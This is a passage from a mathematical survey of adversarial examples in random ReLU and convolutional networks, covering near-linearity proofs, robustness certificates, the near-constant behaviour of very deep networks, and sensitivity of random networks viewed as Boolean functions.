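The coin-flip description also makes every direction of the gradient equally likely. Because the network has no biases, $h(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot x$. So the distance at which a linear extrapolation from $x$ reaches zero, $|h(x)|/\|\nabla h(x)\|$, has exactly the same distribution as for a random linear classifier, whatever the depth and widths. Its median at $\|x\| = \sqrt d$ is 0.67. The exponential factor $C_3^{\ell}$ in the theorem comes from bounding the output and the gradient separately, each in its worst case. As long as the function stays nearly linear, the true distance does not grow with depth.

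**Splitting the change of the gradient by layers.** Let $y$ be another point in the ball. Write $D_j^x$ for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of layer $j$ that is on at $x$ and a 0 for every neuron that is off. To get from the gradient at $x$ to the gradient at $y$, one can replace the activation pattern of $x$ by that of $y$ one layer at a time, which gives

$$\nabla h(x) - \nabla h(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \big(W_{\ell+1} D_\ell^x W_\ell \cdots D_{j+1}^x W_{j+1}\big)\,\big(D_j^x - D_j^y\big)\,W_j\,\big(D_{j-1}^y W_{j-1} \cdots D_1^y W_1\big).$$

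The matrix $D_j^x - D_j^y$ is zero except at the neurons of layer $j$ that switch between $x$ and $y$. Each term therefore measures the effect of the switches in one layer, and the proof has to show that all $\ell$ terms are small.

**Bottleneck layers.** The terms must be small for every $y$ in the ball at once. One can prove the bound on a net, a finite set that comes close to every point of the ball, and then extend it to the points in between, as Daniely and Schacham did for directions. The net's size is exponential in the dimension of the ball, and the estimates for a layer fail with probability exponentially small in its width. So a net over a 10,000-dimensional ball has far too many points for estimates about a layer of 1,000 neurons.

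The proof solves this problem by using the narrowest layer before layer $j$, which Bartlett and colleagues call its bottleneck. In the example with hidden widths 100, 50,000 and 1,000, all input to later layers passes through the first layer's 100 neurons. The image of the ball there lies in a 100-dimensional space, so a net in 100 dimensions is enough for the rest of the network. All later layers have more than 100 neurons, so their failure probabilities stay small when summed over this net. If a later layer were narrower still, the proof would start a new net there.

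The bottleneck also limits how large the ball can be. If it has width $m$, then a ball of radius $R$ around $x$ has an image of radius about $R\sqrt{d_i/m}$ in a later layer of width $d_i \ge m$, up to logarithmic factors. The signal in that layer has length at least $\sqrt{d_i}/2^i$. The ball therefore stays small compared with the signal only if $R$ is well below $\sqrt m$. The proof takes

$$R = \frac{\sqrt{d_{\min}}}{(\ell\log d_{\max})^{80\ell}},$$

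and the width condition ensures that this radius still has room for the gradient step.

In layers that are not much wider than their bottleneck, the counting argument that Daniely and Schacham used for narrowing networks still works, so only a small share of the neurons switch on or off between $x$ and any point of the ball. The output's weight vector over the layer's neurons has a random direction, so its weight is spread evenly over them. Restricting the vector to a small share of the neurons therefore leaves very little of it, even if an adversary picks which ones.

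**Layers that are much wider than their bottleneck.** The share of neurons that switch is still small here, but their number can exceed the dimension of the signal entering the layer. If an adversary could choose freely among so many neurons, it could pick ones whose contributions reinforce each other, and the bound would fail. The proof rules this out because a point in the $m$-dimensional image of the ball determines which neurons switch, and the net has far fewer points than there are subsets of neurons. For any one point, the contributions of the switching neurons have random signs and mostly cancel, as in the two-layer calculation above.

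The proof must also control the gradient between points of the net, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps when neurons switch on or off. Bartlett and colleagues make the net so fine that at most $4m$ neurons in a layer switch between any point and its nearest neighbour in the net. These neurons have little influence in a layer much wider than $m$.

**The sign flip.** Adding up the layers, the gradient changes by at most $C^\ell/(\log d_{\max})^\ell$ anywhere in the ball. For fixed depth this tends to zero as the widths grow, while the gradient itself has norm at least $2^{-(\ell+1)}$. Along the step, the output therefore changes at nearly a constant rate, so

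$$h(x + \eta\nabla h(x)) \approx h(x) + \eta\,\|\nabla h(x)\|^2.$$

If $\eta$ has the opposite sign to $h(x)$ and is large enough, the output goes beyond $-h(x)$. The written proof uses a step $\log d$ times as long as the theorem allows, but the bound on $|h(x)|$ shows that a constant factor is enough.

### Near-linearity as a basis for certificates

The property that produces the attack would also make a good certificate. Suppose one could prove, for a given network, that the gradient differs from $\nabla h(x)$ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere within distance $r$ of $x$. A move of length $s \le r$ then changes the output by at most $s(\|\nabla h(x)\| + \epsilon)$, and a move of length $s$ along the gradient changes it by at least $s(\|\nabla h(x)\| - \epsilon)$. If $\epsilon < \|\nabla h(x)\|$ and $r$ is large enough, the adversarial distance lies between

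$$\frac{|h(x)|}{\|\nabla h(x)\| + \epsilon} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|h(x)|}{\|\nabla h(x)\| - \epsilon}.$$

The lower number is a certified radius, and it is at least 82% of the adversarial distance when $\epsilon$ is a tenth of the gradient's norm. Computing $h(x)$ and $\nabla h(x)$ takes about as much work as running the network a few times, so only the proof of $\epsilon$ requires substantially more.

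Theorem 1.1 does not provide that proof. Its argument shows that a small $\epsilon$ exists for nearly all weight draws, but the given network could be an exception. The obvious way to check is to repeat the argument on the actual weights at every point of the net, but for hidden widths of 100, 50,000 and 1,000, the net at the 100-neuron layer would have more than $10^{45{,}000}$ points. A shorter proof might exist, since the argument uses nets only because they make it convenient to add up probabilities. The search for a shorter proof is covered in the later discussion of certificates for wide networks.

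### How large the networks have to be

The proof of Theorem 1.1 assumes

$$d_{\min} \ge (C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}\log(1/\delta).$$

Even with $C = 1$, one hidden layer and a largest width of 10,000, the power on the right is about $10^{231}$. The narrowest layer cannot be wider than the widest, so $d_{\max}$ has to grow too. If all the widths are equal, the condition first holds at around $10^{781}$ neurons per layer, so no network that anyone could build satisfies it.

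The two-layer theorem has much milder conditions, but they also fail at ordinary sizes. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and moderate confidence, the conditions are $k \ge (\log d)^6$ and $(\log k)^4 \le d/\log d$. At $d = 10{,}000$, the width $k$ must be at least 610,000 to meet the first condition and at most about 310 to meet the second. No width satisfies both until the input dimension $d$ is just under a million.

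These numbers come from loose bounds at each step of the proofs, and there is no sign that networks must be this large to be nearly linear. Still, the case for applying Theorem 1.1 to actual networks rests on experiments, and those of Bubeck and colleagues support it only partly. The networks they tested have hidden layers of equal width, so the experiments do not cover bottlenecks, and the inputs have at most 500 coordinates.

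The two-layer calculation extends roughly to deeper networks whose layers are all wide. ReLU layers hardly alter very small angles, so a short step switches about the same share of neurons in every layer. If that share is $p$, the gradient changes by about $\sqrt{2\ell p}$ times its norm. For a step of length 1 at $d = 10{,}000$, where $p$ is 0.32%, the change is 8% with one hidden layer, 19% with six and a little over half with fifty. At $d = 500$, where $p$ is about 1.4%, it is already about 40% with six hidden layers. This estimate fits the observation that deeper networks needed larger inputs before the one-step attack always worked. It also suggests that near-linearity requires $d$ to be well above $\ell^2$, a far weaker condition than the one in the proof.

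This estimate is for a typical direction, but a certificate requires a bound for the worst direction in the ball, and the two could differ greatly at realistic widths.

### Any width and other activation functions

Both theorems exclude networks whose width is exponential in $d$, and Bubeck and colleagues left that case open. The case matters because very wide random networks approach a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian), and much of the theory of wide networks uses this limit. If the width restriction were essential, exponentially wide networks might be more robust than narrower ones.

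Montanari and Wu (2022) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that adversarial examples exist in two-layer and deeper random networks with no upper limit on the width, including the infinite-width Gaussian process limit. Their attack is again a single gradient step. The results hold for almost any reasonable activation function. For two layers, it must be continuous and not constant, and its derivative must be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial.

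Montanari and Wu avoid the net by proving only that the function is nearly linear along the gradient direction, not throughout a ball. This is difficult because the direction depends on the same weights as the function. In the two-layer case, however, the first weight matrix $W$ affects the activation pattern at $x$ only through $Wx$, so one can hold $Wx$ fixed and treat the rest of $W$ as a fresh random draw.

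This makes it possible to write down how the step changes each hidden neuron's input. The input shrinks very slightly, picks up a little independent noise, and moves by a tiny amount proportional to the neuron's output weight. The first two changes have random effects on the output, which cancel over many neurons. The third always pushes the output towards the opposite sign, so its effects add up to a change of constant size.

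For a ReLU network and an input with $\|x\| = \sqrt d$, a gradient step of length $r$ flips the sign of the output with probability approaching $P(|g| < r)$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian. This limit is 68% for $r = 1$ and 95% for $r = 2$, the same as for a random linear classifier. For the success probability to tend to 1, $r$ must grow with $d$, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

Montanari and Wu also give an explicit bound for two-layer networks with Lipschitz activations, which include ReLU. The failure probability contains a term proportional to $d^{-1/4} + k^{-1/4}$. This sum is 0.2 when $d$ and $k are both 10,000, and reducing it to 0.01 requires both to be 1.6 billion. The rate is still slow, but 1.6 billion is far smaller than $10^{781}$.

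The weaker form of linearity is less useful for certificates, which have to cover every direction. For exponentially wide networks, this argument therefore gives the attack but does not establish the regularity that a certificate could use.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input, such as every location in an image. Its weight matrix therefore has far fewer independent random numbers than entries, so the arguments above do not apply directly.

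Daniely's isoperimetric argument from 2025 covers these networks. Let the input have $n$ positions with $d$ numbers, or channels, at each, so that it has $nd$ coordinates in total. Arrange it as a $d \times n$ matrix $X$ with one column per position. For ReLU networks of constant depth, and inputs whose columns all have the same length, an adversarial example exists with high probability within distance

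$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}\,\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}},$$

where $\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the spectral norm and $\tau$ has to be somewhat larger than $\log d$. There is no restriction on how wide the layers are relative to each other. The number of channels matters more than the number of coordinates because the proof rotates the channels in the same way at every position, which gives it only a $d$-dimensional rotation to work with.

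The quality of this distance bound depends on the input. With 100 channels at 10,000 positions, the input has a million coordinates and the linear benchmark is $\|x\|/1000$. Daniely's bound is about $\tau\|x\|/100$ if the columns of $X$ are unrelated and about $\tau\|x\|/10$ if they are identical. The latter is no longer a small perturbation once $\tau$ is above $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. Natural images would fall in between, because neighbouring positions are similar.

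In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel closed this gap for smooth activation functions. They showed that for inputs with coordinates between $-1$ and 1, a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. If most coordinates are not close to zero, the step's length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{nd}$, which matches the example's benchmark of $\|x\|/1000$ up to a constant.

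Daniely and Mehalel's proof has the same outline as the one for fully connected networks: the output is bounded, the gradient is not small, and the gradient changes by at most a third of its guaranteed size in a ball around the input. The proof adds a bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch a vector. To prove this bound, they split the input into its Fourier frequencies, because a net over all $nd$ dimensions would need much more randomness than the shared weights contain. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, and each frequency involves at most $2d$ dimensions, so ordinary random-matrix estimates work. They then sum the failure probabilities over the $n$ frequencies.

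The result has more conditions than Daniely's. The depth must be constant, the number of channels must not grow too much from one layer to the next, and the activation function must have a bounded second derivative. The last condition excludes ReLU but allows its smooth variants, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. Both convolutional theorems for ReLU-like networks also require the number of input channels to be large relative to, or at least of the order of, the logarithm of the number of positions, which is hardly true of an ordinary photograph with three colour channels.

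All of the ReLU theorems require constant depth, but Daniely also considers odd activations, for which $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$, such as the arctangent. A network with such activations satisfies $h(-x) = -h(x)$, so positive and negative outputs take up equal shares of the rotated inputs at any depth. If the first layer is random and independent of the rest, then with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, either an adversarial example exists within the distance above or the output is exactly zero, with no restriction on width or depth. For a fully connected network with $d = 10{,}000$ and $\|x\| = 100$, this guarantees a distance of at most 10.9 for 95% of weight draws. ReLU networks lack this symmetry, so a deep one need not give both signs equally often.

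## Very deep random networks, which are nearly constant

The guarantees for deep random networks get weaker as the depth grows, and not only because the proofs are loose. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* also contains a converse, Theorem 3.1, about networks so deep that they have no adversarial examples at all. Let the input dimension $d$ be sufficiently large, and let the network have $\ell \ge d^3$ hidden layers of equal width $k$, where

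$$(\ell d)^{20} \le k \le e^{\sqrt{\ell}}.$$

Then, with probability at least 0.9, all unit vectors $x$ and $y$ satisfy

$$\frac{|h(x)-h(y)|}{|h(x)|} \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{d}},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant.

For large $d$ the right-hand side is below 1, so the output has the same sign everywhere on the unit sphere. Without biases, rescaling an input never changes the sign, so all non-zero inputs give the same sign and no perturbation of any length gives the opposite one. In effect the network computes $c\|x\|$, where $c$ is a random number that depends on the weights. As a classifier it is constant, and no function is simpler. The worst-case hardness results use constant classifiers built by hand, but here ordinary random weights produce one.

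The theorem allows a failure probability of 0.1 partly because $c$ is roughly Gaussian and is sometimes so close to zero that small variations in the output can change its sign.

The required sizes are again far too large to be practical. For $d = 100$ input coordinates, the conditions require a million layers with at least $10^{160}$ neurons each. Even a million layers is too few for the proof as written, because with its constants a depth of exactly $d^3$ suffices only when $d$ is above roughly ten billion. The effect behind the theorem appears at much smaller sizes.

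### How a layer pulls inputs together

Take two inputs at an angle $\theta$ and pass both through one wide random ReLU layer. Lemma 3.2 of the same paper implies that the new angle $\theta'$ is close to the solution of

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} + \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)\cos\theta.$$

The angle shrinks because the ReLU removes negative values. If two inputs are perpendicular, each neuron receives two independent Gaussian numbers, one from each input. Before the ReLU, the products of these pairs average to zero over the layer. After it, both numbers are zero or positive, so the average product is positive and the angle between the two hidden vectors falls from 90° to about 71°, with cosine $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. Opposite inputs end up 90° apart, because no neuron is on for both.

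Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from a right angle, gives:

| Hidden layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 90° | 71° | 60° | 53° | 47° | 43° | 29° | 4.8° | 0.53° |

The contraction slows down as the angle gets smaller. A small angle $\theta$ loses only about $\theta^2/(3\pi)$ per layer, so two inputs that start at an angle $\theta_0$ finish at roughly

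$$\frac{\theta_0}{1 + \ell\theta_0/(3\pi)}.$$

After $\ell$ layers, the angle between the hidden vectors of any two inputs is at most about $3\pi/\ell \approx 9.4/\ell$ radians, whatever the angle between the inputs. Because the last layer is linear, its outputs for the two inputs are also nearly equal if the inputs have the same norm.

This calculation assumes very wide layers. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, worked out the correction for finite width and checked it against thousands of simulated networks. In a network of constant width $n$, random fluctuations multiply a typical angle by an extra factor of about $e^{-1/n}$ per layer. This effect dominates after roughly $n$ layers, and the angle then falls exponentially.

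Jakub and Nica also trained 45 architectures for one epoch on each of three image datasets. The architectures with the smallest predicted angles before training tended to have the lowest accuracy afterwards. Networks in this regime are therefore poor starting points for training, which limits what we can learn from them about trained networks.

Bartlett and colleagues extend the argument from one pair of inputs to all pairs by using a net over the sphere. They show that every pair of net points contracts, then bound how far the network can separate an input from its nearest net point. This bound allows each layer to stretch distances by a factor of 4, or $4^\ell$ over $\ell$ layers, so the net has to be exponentially fine. For $d = 100$ and a million layers, their bound on the number of net points has about 300 million digits.

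### Small ripples with steep slopes

Although the network is nearly constant, its gradient is not small. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient at a fixed input has norm of order $\sqrt d$ at any depth, if the layers are wide enough. Under the paper's scaling, the output at a unit vector is about 1 in size, and a random linear function with outputs of that size would have a gradient norm of the same order.

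The contraction formula explains how both can be true. If two inputs start much closer than $9.4/\ell$ radians, the formula leaves their angle almost unchanged. The function therefore keeps its full slope over very short distances but flattens out over longer ones, so its graph over the sphere is nearly constant, with small, steep ripples.

*Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (2024) describes the same behaviour in the infinite-width limit. As depth grows, the values of ReLU networks converge on average, while norms that also measure slopes diverge. At any depth, at least 99% of the function's variance lies in fewer than a handful of frequencies, so these functions are very simple by that measure even though their slopes are not small.

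The ripples matter when $c$ is close to zero. *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) studies the expected size of boundaries such as the one between positive and negative outputs. As depth grows, this size can vanish, stay constant or grow exponentially, depending on a single parameter of the activation function. For ReLU it stays constant, because ReLU layers preserve very small angles. Most very deep ReLU networks have no boundary, so the average must come from the rare draws with $c$ near zero, whose boundaries must be very long and convoluted.

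Montanari and Wu make a related objection to Theorem 3.1 as an example of robustness. They point out that the network is unbalanced, meaning that it gives one sign to every input. If each sign covered a fair share of the sphere, the isoperimetric inequality would guarantee adversarial examples at any depth. They suspect that a single gradient step would have more trouble finding them, because the function gets rougher with depth. (They also describe the example as exponentially deep, but a depth of $d^3$ is enough.)

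Subtracting $c\|x\|$ from the output is one way to balance the network, but it makes it extremely fragile. The remaining ripples have a typical height of about $6.7/\ell$ on the unit sphere and a slope of about $\sqrt d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and 1,000 very wide layers, the median distance to a sign change is about 0.0045% of the input's length, compared with 0.67% for a random linear classifier. The slope stays nearly constant over a much longer distance, so one gradient step should still change the sign. The original network is robust only because its ripples are small compared with $c$.

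### The depth at which adversarial examples disappear

Theorem 1.1 covers constant depth and Theorem 3.1 covers depth $d^3$ or more. Bartlett and colleagues say they do not know how sensitivity to perturbations decreases between these depths. The bounds of Dirksen and colleagues show that the decrease does not come from a smaller slope, but they do not give the depth at which the output's sign stops changing.

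The contraction formula gives a rough answer for very wide networks. Suppose again that a typical output on the unit sphere has size 1. The slope is about $\sqrt d$ and stays near that value over a distance of order $1/\ell$, so moving along the gradient changes the output by at most a constant times $\sqrt d/\ell$.

Searching the whole sphere changes the output little more than moving between two fixed points. Roughly $\ell^d$ points, spaced about $1/\ell$ apart, cover the sphere. The outputs at any two of them differ by a Gaussian amount of typical size at most $9.4/\ell$, so the largest difference is of order $\sqrt{d\log\ell}/\ell$. Between neighbouring points, the output can change further by at most the same order, because Dirksen and colleagues prove a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{d\log\ell}$.

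By this estimate, adversarial examples disappear once the depth is well above $\sqrt d$, apart from a logarithmic factor. This agrees with the previous section's estimate that networks are nearly linear when $d$ is well above $\ell^2$. For $d = 10{,}000$, a single gradient step should stop working at the median input after about 200 layers, and for most weight draws no adversarial examples should remain after several thousand. Theorem 3.1 would need $10^{12}$ layers. These estimates are not proved, and at realistic widths the random fluctuations that Jakub and Nica describe could move the threshold.

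### What the product of norms certifies

Since the sign never changes, a certificate of any radius would be true. The product of spectral norms gives one that is almost zero.

With the usual weight variance of $1/k$, a square layer has spectral norm about 2, while the ReLU shrinks the signal by a factor of $1/\sqrt 2$. The product of norms assumes that a perturbation doubles at every layer and loses nothing to the ReLU. Relative to the signal, the bound on the perturbation therefore grows by

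$$2\sqrt 2 \approx 2.8$$

per layer. Rescaling the weights does not help, because it changes the norm and the signal by the same factor. Over 1,000 layers the bound grows by a factor of about $10^{451}$, and the last layer costs another factor of about $\sqrt k$. The certified radius is thus less than $10^{-451}$ of the input's length, which is too small to represent in standard 64-bit arithmetic.

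For networks that narrow sharply at every layer, the same certificate lost only a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ per layer, and the depth was small. Here the loss is exponential in the depth, which grows with $d$.

The exact Lipschitz constant would give a far better certificate, but still a weak one. The results of Dirksen and colleagues imply that it would certify a radius of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d\log\ell}$. Bounding the slope only near $x$ cannot do much better, because the gradient at $x$ already limits the radius to the linear benchmark, which is $0.67\|x\|/\sqrt d$ at the median. A certificate based only on slopes therefore cannot show that this network is much more robust than a random linear classifier.

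### Could a short proof follow the contraction?

A proof could certify the contraction one layer at a time. It would track a cone that contains every hidden vector the inputs can produce, and show that each layer maps the cone into a narrower one.

That step is false for a general cone. Let $v$ be the cone's axis, and scale the weights so that the signal keeps its length. About half of the neurons are on at $v$, and their weights form a matrix with $k/2$ rows and $k$ columns, whose spectral norm is about $1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.4$. Some small deviations from $v$ therefore grow by a factor of 2.4 in one layer, and the cone gets wider. Repeating the argument over 1,000 layers gives a factor of about $10^{383}$, which is little better than $10^{451}$.

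Actual inputs avoid these bad directions. Their hidden vectors form a $d$-dimensional surface inside a $k$-dimensional space, and the next weight matrix is independent of that surface. A cone does not record this information. A better proof could keep the $k \times d$ matrix of slopes from the input to each layer, which takes polynomial time to compute at any one input. But that matrix describes the network only while the activation pattern stays fixed, and with a fixed pattern the network is linear and not robust. The network is nearly constant only because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Over the whole sphere, every neuron in the first layer is unstable, since it is on at exactly one of $x$ and $-x$ for almost every $x$.

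A useful certificate would thus have to describe the combined effect of a huge number of switches without listing every case. The known proofs do this with nets. Dirksen and colleagues control how many neurons switch between nearby inputs, so they can use a much coarser net than Bartlett and colleagues, but its size is still exponential in $d$. Neither proof certifies a given network, and neither does the proof of Theorem 1.1.

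Most random draws of the weights give a robust network that computes a very simple, nearly constant function. It is an open question whether a typical network like this has a short proof of its robustness. No published work appears to give such a proof, or evidence that none exists.

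## Random networks as simple functions of bit strings

Very deep random networks are simple because they give almost every input the same answer. Random networks of ordinary depth do not, but researchers often call them simple too. Most of the evidence concerns Boolean functions, which take a string of $n$ bits and return one bit. One can write such a function out as a truth table, a list of its answers to all $2^n$ strings. "Simple" then has three common meanings:

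- A function has low Kolmogorov complexity if a short program computes it. No algorithm can calculate this complexity in general.
- A function has a compressible truth table if a standard compression algorithm can shorten the list of answers. Researchers use this as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.
- A function is insensitive if one has to flip many input bits to change its answer. The number of positions in which two strings differ is their Hamming distance.

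Only insensitivity is directly about robustness, and it depends heavily on whether an adversary or chance picks the bits.

### Compressible truth tables

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled up to ten billion sets of random weights for a ReLU network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128} \approx 3\times10^{38}$ Boolean functions, nearly all of which the network can express. The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(89r)$, so the most common one made up roughly 1% of the draws. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice.

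They measured compressibility by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the words that a compression algorithm needs in its dictionary to rebuild the truth table. Every function that came up often had low complexity. The size of the smallest Boolean formula and two measures of sensitivity gave a similar picture. A general bound from information theory predicts this pattern:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

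where $P(f)$ is the probability of drawing the function $f$, $\tilde K(f)$ is its approximate complexity, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The bound makes complex functions rare, but it does not make every simple function common.

Valle Pérez and colleagues extended their results from random networks to trained ones by assuming that training picks almost uniformly among the weights that fit the data. A trained network would then behave like a random network that fits the data. This assumption made random networks a standard model of the bias towards simple functions, but its accuracy seems to vary. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that gradient training beats random sampling on small training sets and that this advantage generally shrinks as the sets grow.

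The main criticism of this reading is that a typical draw can be complex even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, because there are far more complex functions (about $2^K$ of complexity $K$). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this on seven-bit functions in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by adding up the probabilities at each level of complexity. For ReLU networks, and for tanh networks with small weights, the total was nearly the same at every level. With large weights, the tanh networks still produced the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as often as an average function, but most draws were complex.

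A random seven-bit ReLU network is therefore much simpler than a uniformly chosen function, which almost always has close to the maximum complexity. But the network's complexity could take almost any value, so it is not reliably simple.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises the more basic problem that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language, and for a single function the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Any probability distribution also favours "simple" functions if simplicity is defined from the distribution itself, by giving likely functions short codes. Lempel-Ziv complexity avoids this second objection because it was not designed around neural networks. The experiments are therefore informative about Lempel-Ziv complexity, but extending their results to Kolmogorov complexity needs a separate argument.

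### How many flips change the answer

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied insensitivity instead, which let them prove theorems about long strings. They write each bit as $-1$ or $1$, so every string of $n$ bits has norm $\sqrt n$, and they take the sign of the network's output as its answer.

Their proofs approximate a very wide network by a Gaussian process, which works because each neuron adds up many independent random terms. If two strings differ in $k$ bits, the cosine of the angle between them is $1 - 2k/n$. Applying the previous section's contraction formula to this cosine once per hidden layer gives the correlation between the outputs. For small $k/n$ and a network without biases, it is still about

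$$1 - \frac{2k}{n}.$$

Strings that differ in a small share of their bits therefore have almost perfectly correlated outputs. Biases make the correlation even higher.

Theorem 1 concerns the nearest string with a different answer. Let $z$ be the size of the output at a string $x$, in units of its standard deviation, and count the strings at Hamming distance $a\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ whose output has the opposite sign. As $n$ grows, the expected count tends to zero if $a < z/2$ and to infinity if $a \ge z/2$. This puts the nearest such string at a distance of about $\frac z2\sqrt{n/\ln n}$. The average of $z$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average distance is

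$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}},$$

or more if the network has biases.

The proof compares two exponentials. A particular string at distance $k$ has the opposite sign with probability of roughly $e^{-z^2n/(8k)}$, and there are roughly $e^{k\ln(n/k)}$ strings at that distance. At $k = a\sqrt{n/\ln n}$, the exponents are about

$$-\frac{z^2}{8a}\sqrt{n\ln n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac a2\sqrt{n\ln n},$$

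and they cancel at $a = z/2$.

Only half of this result is proved for typical networks. A count whose average tends to zero is almost always zero, so very few networks have a differently classified string much closer than the stated distance. An average that tends to infinity doesn't guarantee that the count is usually positive, because a few networks with very large counts could account for it. De Palma and colleagues rely on experiments and a heuristic argument for the claim that an attacker can usually succeed at about this distance.

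Flipping one bit changes the output by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $2/\sqrt n$, so the best of the $n$ possible flips changes it by about $2\sqrt{2\ln n}/\sqrt n$. If every later flip were as good, an output of size 1 would reach zero after $\sqrt{n/(8\ln n)} \approx 0.354\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ flips. The constant in the theorem is 0.399, compared with 0.354 from this heuristic.

Two corrections close the gap. The output's average size is 0.80 rather than 1, and the attacker flips the most effective bits first, so after about $\sqrt n$ flips the next best one changes the output by only about $2\sqrt{\ln n}/\sqrt n$. Together these give exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. The corrected calculation treats the network as a random linear classifier, so near-linearity explains both this attack and the one-step gradient attack.

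Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the average number of random bit flips needed to change the network's classification. Starting from any string and flipping bits in random order, without repeats, it takes at least a constant fraction of $n$ flips on average. The proof treats the network's output as a function of the share of bits flipped, which follows a continuous random curve whose distribution does not depend on $n$. A continuous curve that starts away from zero cannot reach zero immediately, so the average share of bits flipped before the classification changes is positive.

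Treating the output as a random walk gives a rough value for that share. After $k$ flips, the variance of the total change is about $4k/n$, which reaches the variance of the output at $k = n/4$. Simulations give about $n/3$.

For $n = 10{,}000$, the formulas give about 13 chosen flips or about 3,300 random ones to change the classification. A function chosen uniformly from all Boolean functions almost always has a differently classified string one flip away, and random flips change its answer after two steps on average. Random networks are much less sensitive than this, and De Palma and colleagues call them simple in that sense. Yet the same theorem implies that they are fragile to chosen changes, since an attacker who knows the weights needs to flip only 0.13% of the bits, and this share shrinks as $n$ grows.

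Flipping $k$ bits moves the input a Euclidean distance of $2\sqrt k$. Thirteen flips move it about 7.2, or 7% of its norm of 100, and 3,300 random flips move it 115. An attacker who can change every coordinate slightly needs to move it only about 0.67. De Palma and colleagues remark that their theorems extend to continuous inputs on a sphere if squared Euclidean distance replaces Hamming distance. This cannot be right for Theorem 1, because the theorem's distance grows with $n$ and the distance a gradient attack needs does not.

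### Experiments on random and trained networks

De Palma and colleagues tested their formulas on ReLU networks with two hidden layers of $n$ neurons each and no biases. They searched greedily, at each step flipping the bit that moved the output furthest towards zero. Averaged over 1,000 random networks for each $n$, the number of flips scaled as $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$ for $n$ above about 100. The fitted constant was 0.405, about 1.5% above the theoretical 0.399. The number of flips also rose in proportion to the size of the output at the starting string, as the theorem predicts.

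A greedy search can miss the smallest set of bit flips that changes a string's classification, so the paper also reports an exhaustive search on smaller networks. With 150 input bits, the exhaustive search found that one flip was enough for 29% of strings and that 15% needed five or more. The greedy search gave 32% and 16%. Its figure for single flips is higher only because each search ran on its own random networks. The exhaustive search went no further than 150 bits, but for larger networks the greedy search still gives an upper bound on the number of flips needed, because the flips it finds do change the classification.

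They then trained 400 networks of this kind to tell odd from even MNIST digits, after turning each image into 784 black or white pixels. The networks were right on 98.8% of test images on average. Changing a trained network's answer took close to the 4.3 flips that the formula gives for an untrained network when the input was a random string of pixels, and more when it was a real image. In a separate analysis of 20 trained networks, correctly classified test images were 10.5 flips from a change of answer on average, and misclassified ones 2.3. Training roughly doubled the distance for real images, but 10.5 flips is only 1.3% of the pixels.

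In their paper on robustness guarantees, De Palma and colleagues moved to real-valued inputs and a wider range of networks, including ones with convolutions, pooling and connections that skip layers. They again take the limit of infinite width. For a fixed input $x$ with $n$ coordinates, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sign does not change within an $\ell_1$ distance of

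$$r = \frac{\delta\,\|x\|_2}{2M}\cdot\frac{\sqrt\pi}{\sqrt\pi + 6\sqrt{\ln(4n)} + 4\sqrt{\ln(2n)}\,\ln n}.$$

Here $M$ is 1 for fully connected networks and larger for networks that pool many pixels together before the output.

The proof bounds how much the output can change over the $\ell_1$ ball. Dudley's theorem bounds the average largest change in terms of how many small Euclidean balls it takes to cover the $\ell_1$ ball. The Borell–TIS inequality then implies that the largest change rarely exceeds its average by much. Except in those rare cases, the output can reach zero in the ball only if it is already within this bound of zero at $x$, and the probability of that is proportional to $r$.

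A ball in any other $\ell_p$ norm fits inside a suitable $\ell_1$ ball. This gives the earlier Euclidean lower bound, of order $1/\sqrt n$ relative to the input's norm up to logarithms, and the same scaling in every other norm. The constants are far from sharp, as De Palma and colleagues acknowledge. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\|x\|_2 = 100$, the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.003 on the median Euclidean distance, while the actual median for a random linear classifier is 0.67.

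They call $1/\sqrt n$ the universal scaling of adversarial perturbations because it matches upper bounds that other researchers derived from the geometry of high-dimensional data. Those upper bounds do not apply to the nearly constant networks of the previous section, where the lower bound holds but is far smaller than the perturbation actually needed.

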